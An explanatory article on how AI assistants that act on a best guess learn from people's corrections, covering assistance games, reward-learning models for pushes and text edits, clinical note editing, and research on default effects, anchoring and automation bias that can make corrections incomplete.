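# Defaults, anchoring and under-correction when an AI assistant acts on a guess

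## An assistant that guesses and a person who may correct it

AI assistants often have to act before they know what a person wants. A heating system picks a temperature, an email program drafts a reply, and a household robot starts on dinner. In such cases the assistant can act on its best guess. A *committed guess* is an action, setting, label or draft that the assistant puts in place before the person has said what they want, and that stands unless the person changes it. Any change the person makes to it is a *correction*. A correction fixes the current outcome and gives the assistant evidence about what to do next time. The quality of that evidence depends on how people respond to a guess that is already in place.

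### Reward and the assistance game

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect a high score, called *reward*. For an assistant, the reward that matters is a numerical measure of how good an outcome is for the person. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) begins its case for human feedback with the difficulty of writing down such a measure. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by endlessly dumping and cleaning up the same dirt.

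If nobody can write down the reward, the assistant can keep a list of candidate rewards and give each a probability. "Uncertainty about reward" means only this here. A heating assistant might put most of the probability on the person wanting 23 degrees, some on 21 and a little on 18. It then updates these probabilities based on what the person does or says.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled the situation as a two-player game between a human and a robot. The game starts with a randomly drawn state of the world and set of reward parameters, written θ (theta), which encode what the human wants. Only the human sees θ, but both players know how likely each value was. At every step, both see the state of the world, act, observe each other's action and receive the same reward, which depends on θ. They called this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, after the older problem of inferring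 from someone's behaviour what reward they are pursuing; most later writers call it an *assistance game*. Because the players share the reward, the robot benefits from learning about θ only to the extent that it leads to better help. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) presents a closely related hidden-goal model, in which the person picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, and the assistant sees every action but never the goal.

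### Learning first, or learning while acting

The simplest way to play has two phases. The robot first learns the reward, then acts on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work through a small case. A human first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. Suppose the human makes two staples whenever θ is below one third. If the robot starts out treating all values of θ as equally likely, seeing two staples leaves it with an even spread between 0 and one third. It acts on the average, one sixth, and makes 90 staples with no further input from the human.

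The same case shows that an action's meaning depends on how the person came to choose it. Let θ be 0.49. Taken alone, making two staples is slightly better for the human than making one of each item (1.02 against 1.00). But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9, while one of each would lead it to make 50 of both, worth 50. A human who understands the robot therefore makes one of each, giving up 0.02 to inform it. A robot that assumes every move is the human's immediate favourite will misjudge this person, because it observes the move correctly but has the wrong model of how the person chooses.

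Rohin Shah, first author of *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), explained on the podcast TalkRL what an assistant gains by combining reward learning with acting. In his example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make the crust, wait for her to come home, ask about the filling and then finish the pie. A system with separate modules for learning the reward and acting on it cannot form this plan, because the acting module cannot ask questions.

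Shah describes two other benefits. A robot that knows which tasks it is likely to do can ask only questions relevant to them, whereas one designed only to learn the reward might ask Alice where she would hide if Martians landed. The first robot can also learn by watching Alice in the middle of a task. For example, when she starts collecting ingredients, it fetches the mixing bowl.

An ideal assistant needs a lot of computation, because it keeps a probability for every reward the person might have and plans around how each will change. Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, proved that choosing the best help is PSPACE-complete, even when the result of every action is certain. This puts it among problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. For years researchers solved only toy versions, but Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025),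 in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible target buildings. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first provably efficient learning methods for assistance games that the players repeat many times. These methods guarantee about 63 per cent of the reward from the best joint play, and the paper proves that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

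### Three strategies

An assistant may have a task to do without knowing which of several goals the person has. Fern and Tadepalli list three things it can do: ask, help with many of the possible goals at once, or help with the most likely one.

The obvious course is for the assistant to ask first, and this is often right. Asking takes the person's time and attention, and it works only if the two can understand each other. Fern and Tadepalli doubted that people and the software of 2010 could, but current assistants converse fluently, so this is mostly no longer a problem. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* points out another difficulty, which is that designers who collect instructions before the work begins do so when the person is least sure what information would help. When people explain a task to each other, they tend to keep explaining as they watch the attempt.

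*An assistant can do the shared parts first.* The pie crust is one example. Another is digging a foundation in the Minecraft game, which requires very little knowledge of the house, whereas the final decorations require a great deal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) formalizes this idea as a "delayed specification" game, in which the assistant can learn nothing about the reward until some later time. Until then, its best course trades off expected reward against its ability to serve a range of possible rewards once the true one is known. This approach only delays the choice, since somebody has to choose a filling once the crust is done.

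*Guess, and let the person correct.* The assistant commits to the most likely option and watches what happens. Fern and Tadepalli show how quickly this can work in a simplified setting where the assistant offers help with one action before each of the person's moves. It picks the action that suits the goals with the highest total probability. If the person does something else, the assistant rules out every goal that the offered help would have suited or that doesn't fit what the person did. The remaining goals have at most half the earlier total probability. With sixteen equally likely goals, the assistant therefore makes at most four wrong offers before it knows the person's goal.

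An assistant can also infer from one correction what else to change. In Minecraft, Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant built some stone walls one block too high. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the rest.

### Why guessing appeals, and what it takes for granted

An assistant that guesses doesn't have to interrupt people with a question. If the guess is right they do nothing, and if it is wrong they make one change, which may be less trouble than answering. A guess also gives them something to react to. Many people couldn't name the temperature they like but know at once when a room is too warm, and the same is true of the tone of a letter or the colour of a wall.

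This second advantage has a limit, because the people who most need a guess to react to are still learning what they want, which makes their reactions the hardest to interpret. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) observes that most methods for inferring preferences assume that people already act on what they want, apart from some random error, and that such methods can fail when people are still finding out. The paper studies a robot that helps someone choose repeatedly among options whose payoffs the person, too, can learn only by trying them. *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, written later by one of the co-authors, says that people often do not know their preferences in advance and that observers often see them while they are still learning.

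The formal models leave out this problem. In the simplified setting behind the result on wrong offers, Fern and colleagues explicitly assume that the person will always "detect and exploit" helpful actions and that unhelpful ones never do harm. This is reasonable for their main applications. One is a program that suggests folders when someone saves a file, and a person who dislikes the suggestions can ignore them and click through as before. But once an assistant has acted on a guess, ignoring the guess means accepting it. The rule for eliminating goals adds another problem. If the person even once goes along with help that does not suit them, the assistant removes their true goal from its list, and no later evidence can restore it.

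For committed guesses, the assumption is that the person notices when a guess is wrong, corrects it all the way to what they want, and still wants what they wanted before they saw it. The assistance game makes the last part true by definition, because θ is fixed at the start and the robot's actions cannot change it.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their assistant on real people, who rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks than when they built alone, and several were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. But each participant built an assigned house five times in a row, the first time for practice, so a wrong block was one that didn't match a known target. The study is good evidence that an assistant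 can use clear corrections, but it provides little evidence about whether people give clear corrections when the only target is their own taste.

Even a willing and clear-headed person can't correct an assistant if no available move would tell it what they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) constructs such a case. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks, and two blocks already stand in a stack. The shape the person wants needs the next block at the side, while the other shape allows it at the side or on top. If the robot starts more than two-thirds sure of the other shape and treats the person's moves as ordinary building, it finishes the wrong structure wherever the person puts the next block. The paper's remedy is for the robot to treat the move as a choice made to inform it. Someone who wanted the other shape could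 have made that clear by putting the block on top, so a block at the side suggests that the person wants the first shape.

### The thermostat

Most of what follows uses a much simpler example. A person prefers a room at 18 degrees Celsius, but the assistant does not know this and sets the heating to 23. The person turns it down to 20 and leaves it there. What should the assistant conclude?

The assistant has only two numbers to go on, 23 and 20, and doesn't see the 18. Under the *literal reading*, whatever result the person corrects to, or leaves uncorrected, is exactly what they want. That would mean the person likes 20 and the assistant should set 20 tomorrow. But the person may have stopped at 20 because it felt like a big enough change from 23. Or an hour in a warm room may have changed what feels comfortable, so that they want 20 now but wouldn't have chosen it when they walked in.

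A *partial correction* is a change in the right direction that stops short of what the person would have chosen without seeing the guess. A *missed correction* is a wrong guess that the person leaves unchanged. *Under-correction* covers both. *Over-correction* means changing a guess that was right.

| Person's own preference | Assistant sets | Person leaves it at | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 23 | 18 | Full correction |
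| 18 | 23 | 20 | Partial correction |
| 18 | 23 | 23 | Missed correction |
| 18 | 18 | 17 | Over-correction |

According to research on human judgement, people under-correct for three main reasons. A *default effect* occurs when people choose an option more often because it takes effect if they do nothing, as when someone leaves the heating at 23 because changing it means getting up. *Anchoring* occurs when a value the person saw first pulls a later judgement towards it, so that after 23, a setting of 20 seems cool enough. *Automation bias* means relying on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, as when someone feels too warm but assumes there must be a reason for 23. These causes can act together, and the assistant can't tell them apart from its guess and the person's final setting alone.

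## How learning systems turn a correction into evidence about reward

An assistant can treat a change from 23 degrees to 20 as evidence about reward only if it has some model of how people come to change a setting. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a model that covers most kinds of feedback. It treats whatever the person does as a choice from a set of options, and assumes that people are more likely to choose options with higher reward. The choice is "implicit" when nobody showed the person a list of options. For example, hitting an off switch is informative because the person could have left it alone.

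### Choosing from a set of options

If a person's reward is r, the probability that they pick option c is

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The number β (beta) describes how reliably the person picks the best option. At zero they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best. Each extra unit of reward multiplies an option's odds by the same factor, so probability rises exponentially with reward. Jeon and colleagues show that this formula adds the fewest further assumptions about someone who settles for an option that is, on average, within a fixed margin of the best.

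The assistant learns from a choice by applying Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability it gave each candidate reward by the probability of the observed choice under that reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose the heating assistant assigns a 60 per cent probability to the person wanting 23 degrees, 30 per cent to 21 and 10 per cent to 18. Let reward fall with the square of the distance from the preferred temperature, let β be one half, and let the dial offer every whole degree from 15 to 26. The person turns the heating down from 23 to 20. Someone who wanted 23 would choose 20 about 0.4 per cent of the time, compared with about 24 per cent for someone who wanted 21 and 5 per cent for someone who wanted 18. After the update, the probabilities are 3 per cent for 23 degrees, 90 per cent for 21 and 7 per cent for 18. If the person wanted 18, their correction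 has lowered the probability the assistant assigns to the right temperature from 10 to 7 per cent.

The options a person had matter as much as the one they chose. Suppose someone leaves the heating at 23. If they could have set the dial to any temperature, the probability that they want 23 rises to 94 per cent and the probability that they want 21 falls to 6 per cent. But if the only control is an off switch that lets the room cool to 15, someone who wants 21 will also leave the heating on, because 23 is closer than 15. Leaving it on then rules out 18, but the probability that they want 21 is still about a third. Jeon and colleagues warn that the system never observes an implicit option set, so it may assume the wrong one and learn the wrong reward.

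The system also has to translate each option into something it can score. It scores a push or a button press by the robot's resulting path, since the action has no reward of its own. For instance, it treats switching a robot off as the path so far followed by standing still. Jeon and colleagues do not discuss text edits, but these fit their category of "improvement", in which a person supplies a better version of what the robot did.

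| What the person does | Options the system assumes they had | What the system infers |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes a robot's arm | Every push they could have given at that moment | The path after this push is better than the paths after other pushes |
| Edits a text | The draft and the edited version | The edited version is better than the draft |
| Switches a machine off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping here is better than carrying on |
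| Does nothing | Switching it off or doing nothing | Carrying on is better than stopping |

If the person could have pushed the robot's arm but did nothing, the system treats this as a push of zero and infers that no push would have helped. Jeon and colleagues suggest that systems also learn from which kind of feedback people choose. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have nudged it probably saw a problem that a nudge would not fix.

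### Pushing a robot arm

Robot arms that work near people have traditionally treated a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way, then returns to its planned path when the person lets go. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), which brings together work they began publishing in 2017, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues argued that people often push a robot because it is doing the task wrong, so the push should change what the robot does after they let go.

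Their robot scores a path by its *features*, which are measurable properties such as how close a cup stays to the table and how upright it is. Its estimate of the reward is a list of weights, θ, with one weight per feature. When someone pushes the arm, the robot works out the path they seem to want by bending its planned path at that point. The two ends stay fixed and the neighbouring stretches follow smoothly, as in an elastic band. It then updates the weights:

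new θ = old θ + α × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

The number α (alpha) sets how far one correction moves the weights. Suppose the planned path scores 0.2 for closeness to the table and 0.9 for uprightness, and the corrected path scores 0.6 and 0.7. With α at 1, the weight on closeness rises by 0.4 and the weight on uprightness falls by 0.2. The robot replans immediately with the new weights, so after a correction near one table it will also carry the cup lower over the next one. The same rule appears in coactive learning, a family of methods in which users supply improved answers rather than ideal ones.

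In the underlying model, the person's reward includes a penalty for effort that grows with the square of the force they apply, so the model assigns higher probability to corrections that improve the task while staying near the robot's own path. But the exact formula for learning from a correction compares it with every other correction the person might have made, which takes too long to compute while someone is holding the arm. Losey and colleagues replace that comparison with an approximation built around the planned path. Under this approximation, the penalty is the same for every candidate θ, so it does not affect what the robot learns. The robot therefore cannot distinguish a person who stopped pushing because the path was right from one who stopped because pushing was hard work.

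A second difficulty is that a robot can learn from the accidental part of a correction. In the example above, the person wanted the cup lower and tilted it by accident, and the robot learned that tilting is acceptable. Losey and colleagues address this by assuming that each push is about one feature, the one that changed most, and updating only that feature's weight. In a simulation with a clumsy person who tended to pull the arm towards their own body, the robot that updated one weight at a time needed corrections at 3.56 time steps on average, compared with 5.24 for the robot that updated every weight.

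In the first of two small user studies, ten people supervised a robot arm that carried a cup at a bad angle, too high above a table, or over a laptop. The learning arm needed significantly less force and less time in contact than an arm that only gave way when pushed and then returned. On a seven-point scale, people rated the learning arm's understanding of what they wanted at 5.10 and the other arm's at 1.70. They did not find the learning arm more predictable.

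In the second study, twelve people compared the two learning rules. Updating one weight at a time produced fewer changes in the wrong direction, and it learned a better final reward when both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong. When only the height was wrong, it preserved the correct angle better but learned the height less well. Neither rule required significantly less force or time than the other.

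These studies established that a robot can learn from a push during a task. They do not show how well people correct a robot towards their own preferences, because the researchers chose the right path and showed it to participants beforehand, much as participants in the Minecraft study were assigned their houses.

People also cannot always fix everything with one push. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-armed robot carrying a bag of groceries towards a wet patch on a table. The person can move only one arm at a time, and moving the first squeezes the bag until they move the second. A robot that learns from each push separately will infer that the person wants the bag squeezed. Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence by adding up the reward of the path after each correction, giving later ones more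 weight, and subtracting the total effort. The robot then compares this score with the best that someone with a given θ could have achieved in the same number of corrections.

That comparison makes the estimate account for effort, because the best achievable score depends on how much effort would have been worthwhile under each θ. In experiments online and with a real robot, the method beat both learning from each push separately and learning only from the final path.

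### Moving the furniture, and watching the clock

Two papers from 2026 extend the method by changing what counts as a correction. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) keep the robot's motion fixed and let the person rearrange the scene until that motion is acceptable. When someone pushes the robot's arm away from a laptop, they also change its posture, path length and distance from the table edge, and any of these could be the reason for the push. If they move the laptop instead, the motion stays the same, so only the laptop can explain the change. A push also can't express preferences that have nothing to do with the robot's position, such as keeping a cup away from a laptop when both are on the table.

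Ngui and colleagues tested the idea with a laptop that the robot should avoid and a cup beside it that didn't matter. None of their models could learn from corrections to the robot's arm that the laptop was the problem. When the corrections moved the laptop, a model that described each object by its position relative to the robot's hand learned something close to the right rule, but other models learned to avoid too wide an area. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so nobody yet knows whether ordinary users would choose to move the laptop or the arm.

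Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, also use the moment at which the person steps in as evidence about reward. Earlier methods mostly compare the planned path with the corrected one and ignore what led up to the correction. Wang and Fitzgerald draw pairs of better and worse behaviour from both before and after the intervention. After it, each point on the corrected path counts as better than the matching point on the planned one. Before it, each moment counts as better than the next, on the assumption that the robot's behaviour looked worse and worse until the person stepped in. In a second version, they assume that the behaviour seemed to improve at first and then to get worse.

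The data were 876 corrections from a study in which 120 people supervised a robot arm picking up and placing objects. Comparing paths after the intervention worked well for inferring the person's goal. Assuming a steady decline beforehand worked best for predicting when the person would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds in the tuning runs. Combining the two did well on both tasks, including for people whose corrections were not in the training data. Wang and Fitzgerald did not use the learned values to control a robot. The data also contain only paths that somebody corrected, so they cannot show how the method would handle errors that people let pass.

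### Edits to text

When someone edits a draft from a language model, the software can record the request, the draft and the final text. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) describe three ways to fine-tune a model (train it further) on these records.

- The edited text can serve as a target, which the model learns to produce in response to the same request.
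- The two versions can serve as a preference pair, from which the model learns to favour the edited text over the draft.
- The amount of editing can serve as a cost, which the model learns to keep low.

The three methods differ most when the person changes nothing. If the system treats the final text as a target, it learns to imitate its own untouched draft. If it treats the amount of editing as a penalty, the draft gets a perfect score of zero. If it treats the draft and the final text as a preference pair, the two are identical and it learns nothing. When the person misses an error, the first two methods therefore reinforce the error, while the third only loses a chance to learn.

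Misra and colleagues point out that when people stop editing halfway, the text may still be far from the best one, and imitating it would then teach the model to fall short. Their guarantee for imitation includes an error that more data cannot remove and that grows as people become less likely to reach the best text. The guarantee for learning from preference pairs has no such term, because a pair shows only that one text is better than another.

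Misra and colleagues tested this with language models playing the users. Each simulated user had a list of stylistic preferences. A "strong" user edited to satisfy the whole list, and a "weak" user picked some of the preferences at random each time and ignored the rest. After training, a strong user edited the new drafts. For summaries, the amount of editing relative to the draft's length was:

| Training method | Trained on strong users' edits | Trained on weak users' edits |
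|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Edited text as target | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both combined | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Training on the edited text almost halved the editing when the training edits were thorough, but barely helped when they were partial. Training on preference pairs was less sensitive to how thorough the edits were. For emails, it cut the editing from about 0.5 to 0.34 with either kind of user, but for summaries it made the results worse when the edits were thorough. Combining the methods gave by far the best summaries. The users who made partial edits were an easy case because they skipped different preferences each time, so every preference appeared somewhere in the thousands of edits. If real people tend to leave the same faults uncorrected, those faults will never show up in the data.

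The theory also assumes that, for any two texts, the chance of someone changing the first into the second, compared with the reverse, depends only on which text is better. This can hold for people who edit rarely or in small steps, but not for someone who readily deletes an unnecessary paragraph but won't write a missing one. Their edits would make short texts look better than they are.

### When the editor knows more than the software

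In the assistance game, both players see the state of the world and only the reward is hidden from the assistant. But a doctor editing an AI's notes may have information the software lacks, such as a test result or a conversation with a colleague. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 clinical encounters in which software drafted a note from the audio of the visit for the clinician to edit. They estimate that over 45 per cent of the notes contained at least one "ungrounded" edit, meaning one that the model's input did not support.

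A language model flagged 57 per cent of the notes, and one of the researchers then reviewed a random sample of 20 of those and confirmed 80 per cent, which gives the estimate. Because the sample was small, the calculation is compatible with anything from about a third to a half of all notes, and it leaves out any cases the model missed. Such edits are common even at the low end of that range.

These edits may be entirely correct, but a model trained to reproduce them learns to write test results it has never seen. Because real clinicians' edits are confidential, Jeong and colleagues tested this on simulated ones. They had three small language models draft summaries of hospital stays from a public database. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the content and style of the summary a clinician had written. Nurse practitioners reviewed a random sample of 25 edits and judged all of them reasonable.

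Training on the raw edits made the models' summaries more like the clinicians' and less faithful to the records. In one model, a measure of medical-term overlap rose from 0.253 to 0.380, while a rating of factual accuracy on a five-point scale fell from 3.39 to 1.94. The other two models changed in the same directions, though accuracy fell by only 0.18 in one. Measuring success by similarity to the edited notes would have shown an improvement in all three.

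The remedy was to split each edit into separate changes, have GPT-5.5 judge whether the patient's records supported each one, and undo the unsupported ones before training. Models trained on these filtered edits kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten hospital stays. In eight, the untrained model's summary was better supported by the records than the summary from the model trained on raw edits. In nine, the summary from the model trained on filtered edits was at least as well supported as the untrained model's. The filter helped even though it agreed with clinicians only about 78 per cent of the time in a check on one model's drafts.

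Jeong and colleagues also tried removing "personal" edits, which reflect one clinician's habits, such as preferring bullet points to prose. The filter was much worse at recognizing these, agreeing with experts in only 13 of 25 cases. Personal edits are noise for a general-purpose model, but they are the main evidence of what a clinician wants when an assistant serves only that clinician. The right filter therefore depends on whose reward the system is meant to learn.

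### What the methods assume about the person

All of these methods rest on assumptions about the person who makes the correction. One is that they noticed the error. The choice formula treats doing nothing as a choice, so someone who overlooks a mistake counts as having preferred it. The formula allows for slips but treats them as rarer when the stakes are higher, even though a serious error can also be hard to spot. The rule for physical corrections avoids this problem, because without a push the two paths are identical and the weights don't change. Preference pairs avoid it in the same way. Wang and Fitzgerald's method depends more on attention, because it assumes that the person was watching as the robot's behaviour got worse. If they looked up late, the method will misjudge the moments they missed.

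Another assumption is that the person could have made any change they liked, so their correction shows exactly what they wanted. Most of the later work relaxes this. Updating one weight at a time allows for clumsy pushes, and scoring whole sequences allows for people who can fix only one thing at once. Letting people move objects enables corrections that they can't make by pushing. Wang and Fitzgerald's pairs and the preference pairs for text require only that the correction be an improvement. The clinical filter handles the opposite problem, where the person can make a change that the assistant couldn't have made.

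The methods also largely assume that the starting point did not influence the person. Li and colleagues include effort in their estimate. Applied to the thermostat, such a method could infer that someone who stopped at 20 to save trouble wanted 18, if it knew how much they minded each degree of change. But effort is only one reason for stopping early. Misra and colleagues let the edit depend on the draft but hold the best text fixed, so a draft can't change what the person wants. In the choice formula, the reward of 20 degrees is the same whether the heating started at 23 or at 15. The formula also makes mistakes equally likely in either direction, so a person who wants 18 is as likely to stop at 16 as at 20.

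## Defaults and why people keep what is already set

Every committed guess is a default, because it takes effect if the person does nothing. The classic field study of defaults, Madrian and Shea's *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), looked at a large US company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically, while letting them opt out. Before that, employees had to sign up. Fifteen months after the change, participation was 48 percentage points higher among new employees and 11 points higher across the company, according to a summary by Choi, Laibson and colleagues. A later review by Laibson, Madrian and Choi found that automatic enrolment raised participation by 26 to 91 points.

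Many of the new employees also kept the contribution rate and the investment fund that the company had picked for them, although few earlier employees had chosen that combination. Madrian and Shea put this down to inertia and to employees taking the default as investment advice, rather than to the two groups wanting different pensions. Later researchers usually add a third explanation, that people judge other options by comparison with the default.

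### Three reasons to leave a setting alone

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, call the three explanations ease, endorsement and endowment. They can operate together, but each implies something different about what an assistant learns when someone keeps its guess.

Keeping a default saves effort, including the mental effort of working out what one would prefer. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salary. Enrolling people by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as adding 50 per cent to whatever they saved. After further experiments, the researchers attributed most of this effect to the mental effort of thinking through savings plans and to people's tendency to put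 off immediate burdens.

If people keep a setting because changing it takes effort, a kept guess reveals little about what they want. Suppose an assistant sets the heating to 23 degrees for someone who wants 21 but won't get up unless the room is at least three degrees off. They leave it at 23, and they would also have left it at 19, so the assistant learns only that its guess was less than three degrees off. Someone who wants 18 does get up, and once they are at the dial they have no reason to stop at 20. If every change takes the same effort, people therefore correct a setting fully or not at all. Partial corrections need some other cause, such as effort that grows with the size of the change.

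Endorsement means that people treat the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study by Tannenbaum and others in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted the person or organization that set them. Someone who finds that the assistant has set the heating to 23 degrees might assume it has seen a forecast of a cold night. If they leave the setting alone, this shows that they trust the assistant, but it may show nothing about what temperature they prefer. The assistant may have been only 60 per cent sure that 23 was right. If it counts their agreement as independent evidence, it becomes more confident because of its own guess.

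Endowment makes the default a reference point, so people see alternatives as gains or losses relative to it, and a loss usually weighs more than a gain of the same size. Lowering the heating from 23 degrees to 20 means giving up warmth to save money, while raising it from 15 to 20 means paying for extra warmth. The same person could reasonably be reluctant to make either change. If they keep the assistant's guess, that may reveal what they now value, but the guess helped shape that preference. The assistant then has to decide whether to serve the preference the person has now or the one they had before. This question does not arise in the assistance game, where the reward is fixed.

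Seeing what people choose under different defaults can help to separate preference from influence, but a single kept guess cannot.

### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared people who had to opt out of an option with people who had to opt in. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, and by about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. The results varied a great deal. Defaults clearly raised uptake in 46 datasets, had no clear effect in ten and clearly lowered it in two. Chance accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in results, so the average is a poor predictor of the effect of any particular default.

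To look for causes, two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each channel. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like recommendations or like the status quo. Effects did not differ detectably with rated ease, which seems to conflict with the Afghan experiment. The experiment is better evidence about effort because the researchers designed it to separate the explanations. The coders had to judge effort from descriptions of studies designed for other purposes. Defaults also worked better for consumer purchases than for environmental choices, possibly because people hold consumer preferences less strongly. Most of the variation remained unexplained.

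Researchers also disagree about how well nudges work in general. Nudges, such as defaults, reminders and labels, change how a choice is presented but leave people free to choose as they like. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022) averaged 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data and estimated an average of 0.04 after correcting for publication bias, which makes the published average too high when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) used a different correction and also estimated an average near zero.

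| What the average covers | Source | Estimate (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults only | Jachimowicz and colleagues | 0.68 (0.53 to 0.83) |
| All nudges, uncorrected | Maier and colleagues | 0.43 (0.38 to 0.48) |
| All nudges, corrected | Maier and colleagues | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| "Structure" nudges, uncorrected | Maier and colleagues | 0.58 (0.50 to 0.66) |
| "Structure" nudges, corrected | Maier and colleagues | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) |

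Defaults belong to the "structure" category. The corrected estimate for that category is much lower than the original, but the interval runs from no effect to a substantial one, and Maier and colleagues call the evidence undecided. They found evidence against an average effect for nudges that provide information or help people follow through on a decision, so the correction weakens the case for those nudges more than the case for defaults. Jachimowicz and colleagues had run their own check for publication bias, which suggested that the missing studies had larger effects, but they warned that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much.

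Several replies questioned whether the overall average means anything. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, looked up the most extreme food studies in the data. In one, researchers moved the vegetarian dishes to a separate section of a menu. In another, a cafeteria served 50% larger portions of pasta and diners ate more, an effect of 3.08 standard deviations. The scientist who ran the pasta study said it involved no nudge. An average of these results doesn't predict the effect of a menu change or a default. Simmons and colleagues also suggested that researchers may not bother to test defaults whose effects seem obvious, which would leave some of the largest effects out of the literature.

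Maier and colleagues replied in a *Rejoinder* on the blog Bayesian Spectacles. They said that in hindsight they would have put "No Overall Evidence" in their title, to avoid implying that every nudge fails. They added that even for the average nudge, their evidence was inconclusive rather than negative. They estimated that 21.5 per cent of the effects exceed 0.3 standard deviations even after correction. They also defended the average as the effect to expect from a nudge picked at random, which could help a government decide whether to use nudges at all. The average is less useful to someone designing an assistant, who already knows that a guess the assistant acts on is a default.

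The near-zero average also depends on the assumption that true effects spread symmetrically around their average. In the data, 91 per cent of the estimates are positive. Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, saw the sharp drop in results below zero as a sign that researchers had suppressed unfavourable findings. A 2026 reassessment, Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, suggests instead that few nudges backfire, most do little and some do a lot. The correction methods rule this out by assuming symmetry, so many small positive effects lead to an estimate that a similar number of negative ones went unpublished. We can't tell from the data alone which explanation is right.

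The reassessment also calculates that, in the critics' own models, effects in the intended direction average between 0.26 and 0.44. An average of only the positive effects is positive even if the typical nudge does nothing, but these figures do show that many nudges could work even in models with a near-zero mean. For defaults, the large shifts in the pension plans and the Afghan experiment are better evidence than any average over nudges, although the published figure of 0.68 may well be too high.

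### How long it lasts

A default can change what people do in the first year without changing much in the long run. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine US firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. The older method, which extrapolates from the first year, gave an average increase in saving of 2.6 per cent of income. Their fullest estimate was 0.6 per cent, 77 per cent less. Automatic enrolment alone added 0.6 per cent, and automatic increases alone 0.2 per cent.

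Part of the shortfall arose because employees often left before they had a full right to their employer's contributions, and on leaving they cashed out 42 per cent of the money in their accounts. This has little to do with whether people accept a default. The other causes are relevant to an assistant. Employees who had to sign up for themselves also started from a default, which was to save nothing. They corrected it slowly, raising their contributions over time and closing much of the gap.

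Many people also refused the automatic increases. Across 21 firms, 43 per cent of employees accepted the first one, 36 per cent the second and 29 per cent the third. Earlier research put acceptance at about 85 per cent, but mostly by counting people who had not opted out before the first increase was due. If an assistant announces that it will set the heating to 23 next week and nobody objects, that is weaker evidence of what people want than someone keeping 23 after a day in the room. Acceptance was higher, at around 60 per cent, in data from the investment company Vanguard, so the 43 per cent is not a general rate. Choi and colleagues suggest that the dates of the increases may have been more noticeable to the employees they studied.

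Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, found a similar pattern in over 100 US pension plans and a panel of UK workers. Automatic enrolment had the usual large effect after 12 months, but by 36 months the average gain in savings was modest. A model of lifetime saving fits this pattern if changing the default feels like a cost of about $250. Earlier studies put that cost at thousands of dollars. Choukhmane's figure is lower because the model lets people who save nothing now make up for it later, so they lose little by waiting. People can therefore leave a default alone for a year or more without being strongly attached to it. An assistant that settles on an estimate after a few weeks without correction does so while its own influence on the user is still strong.

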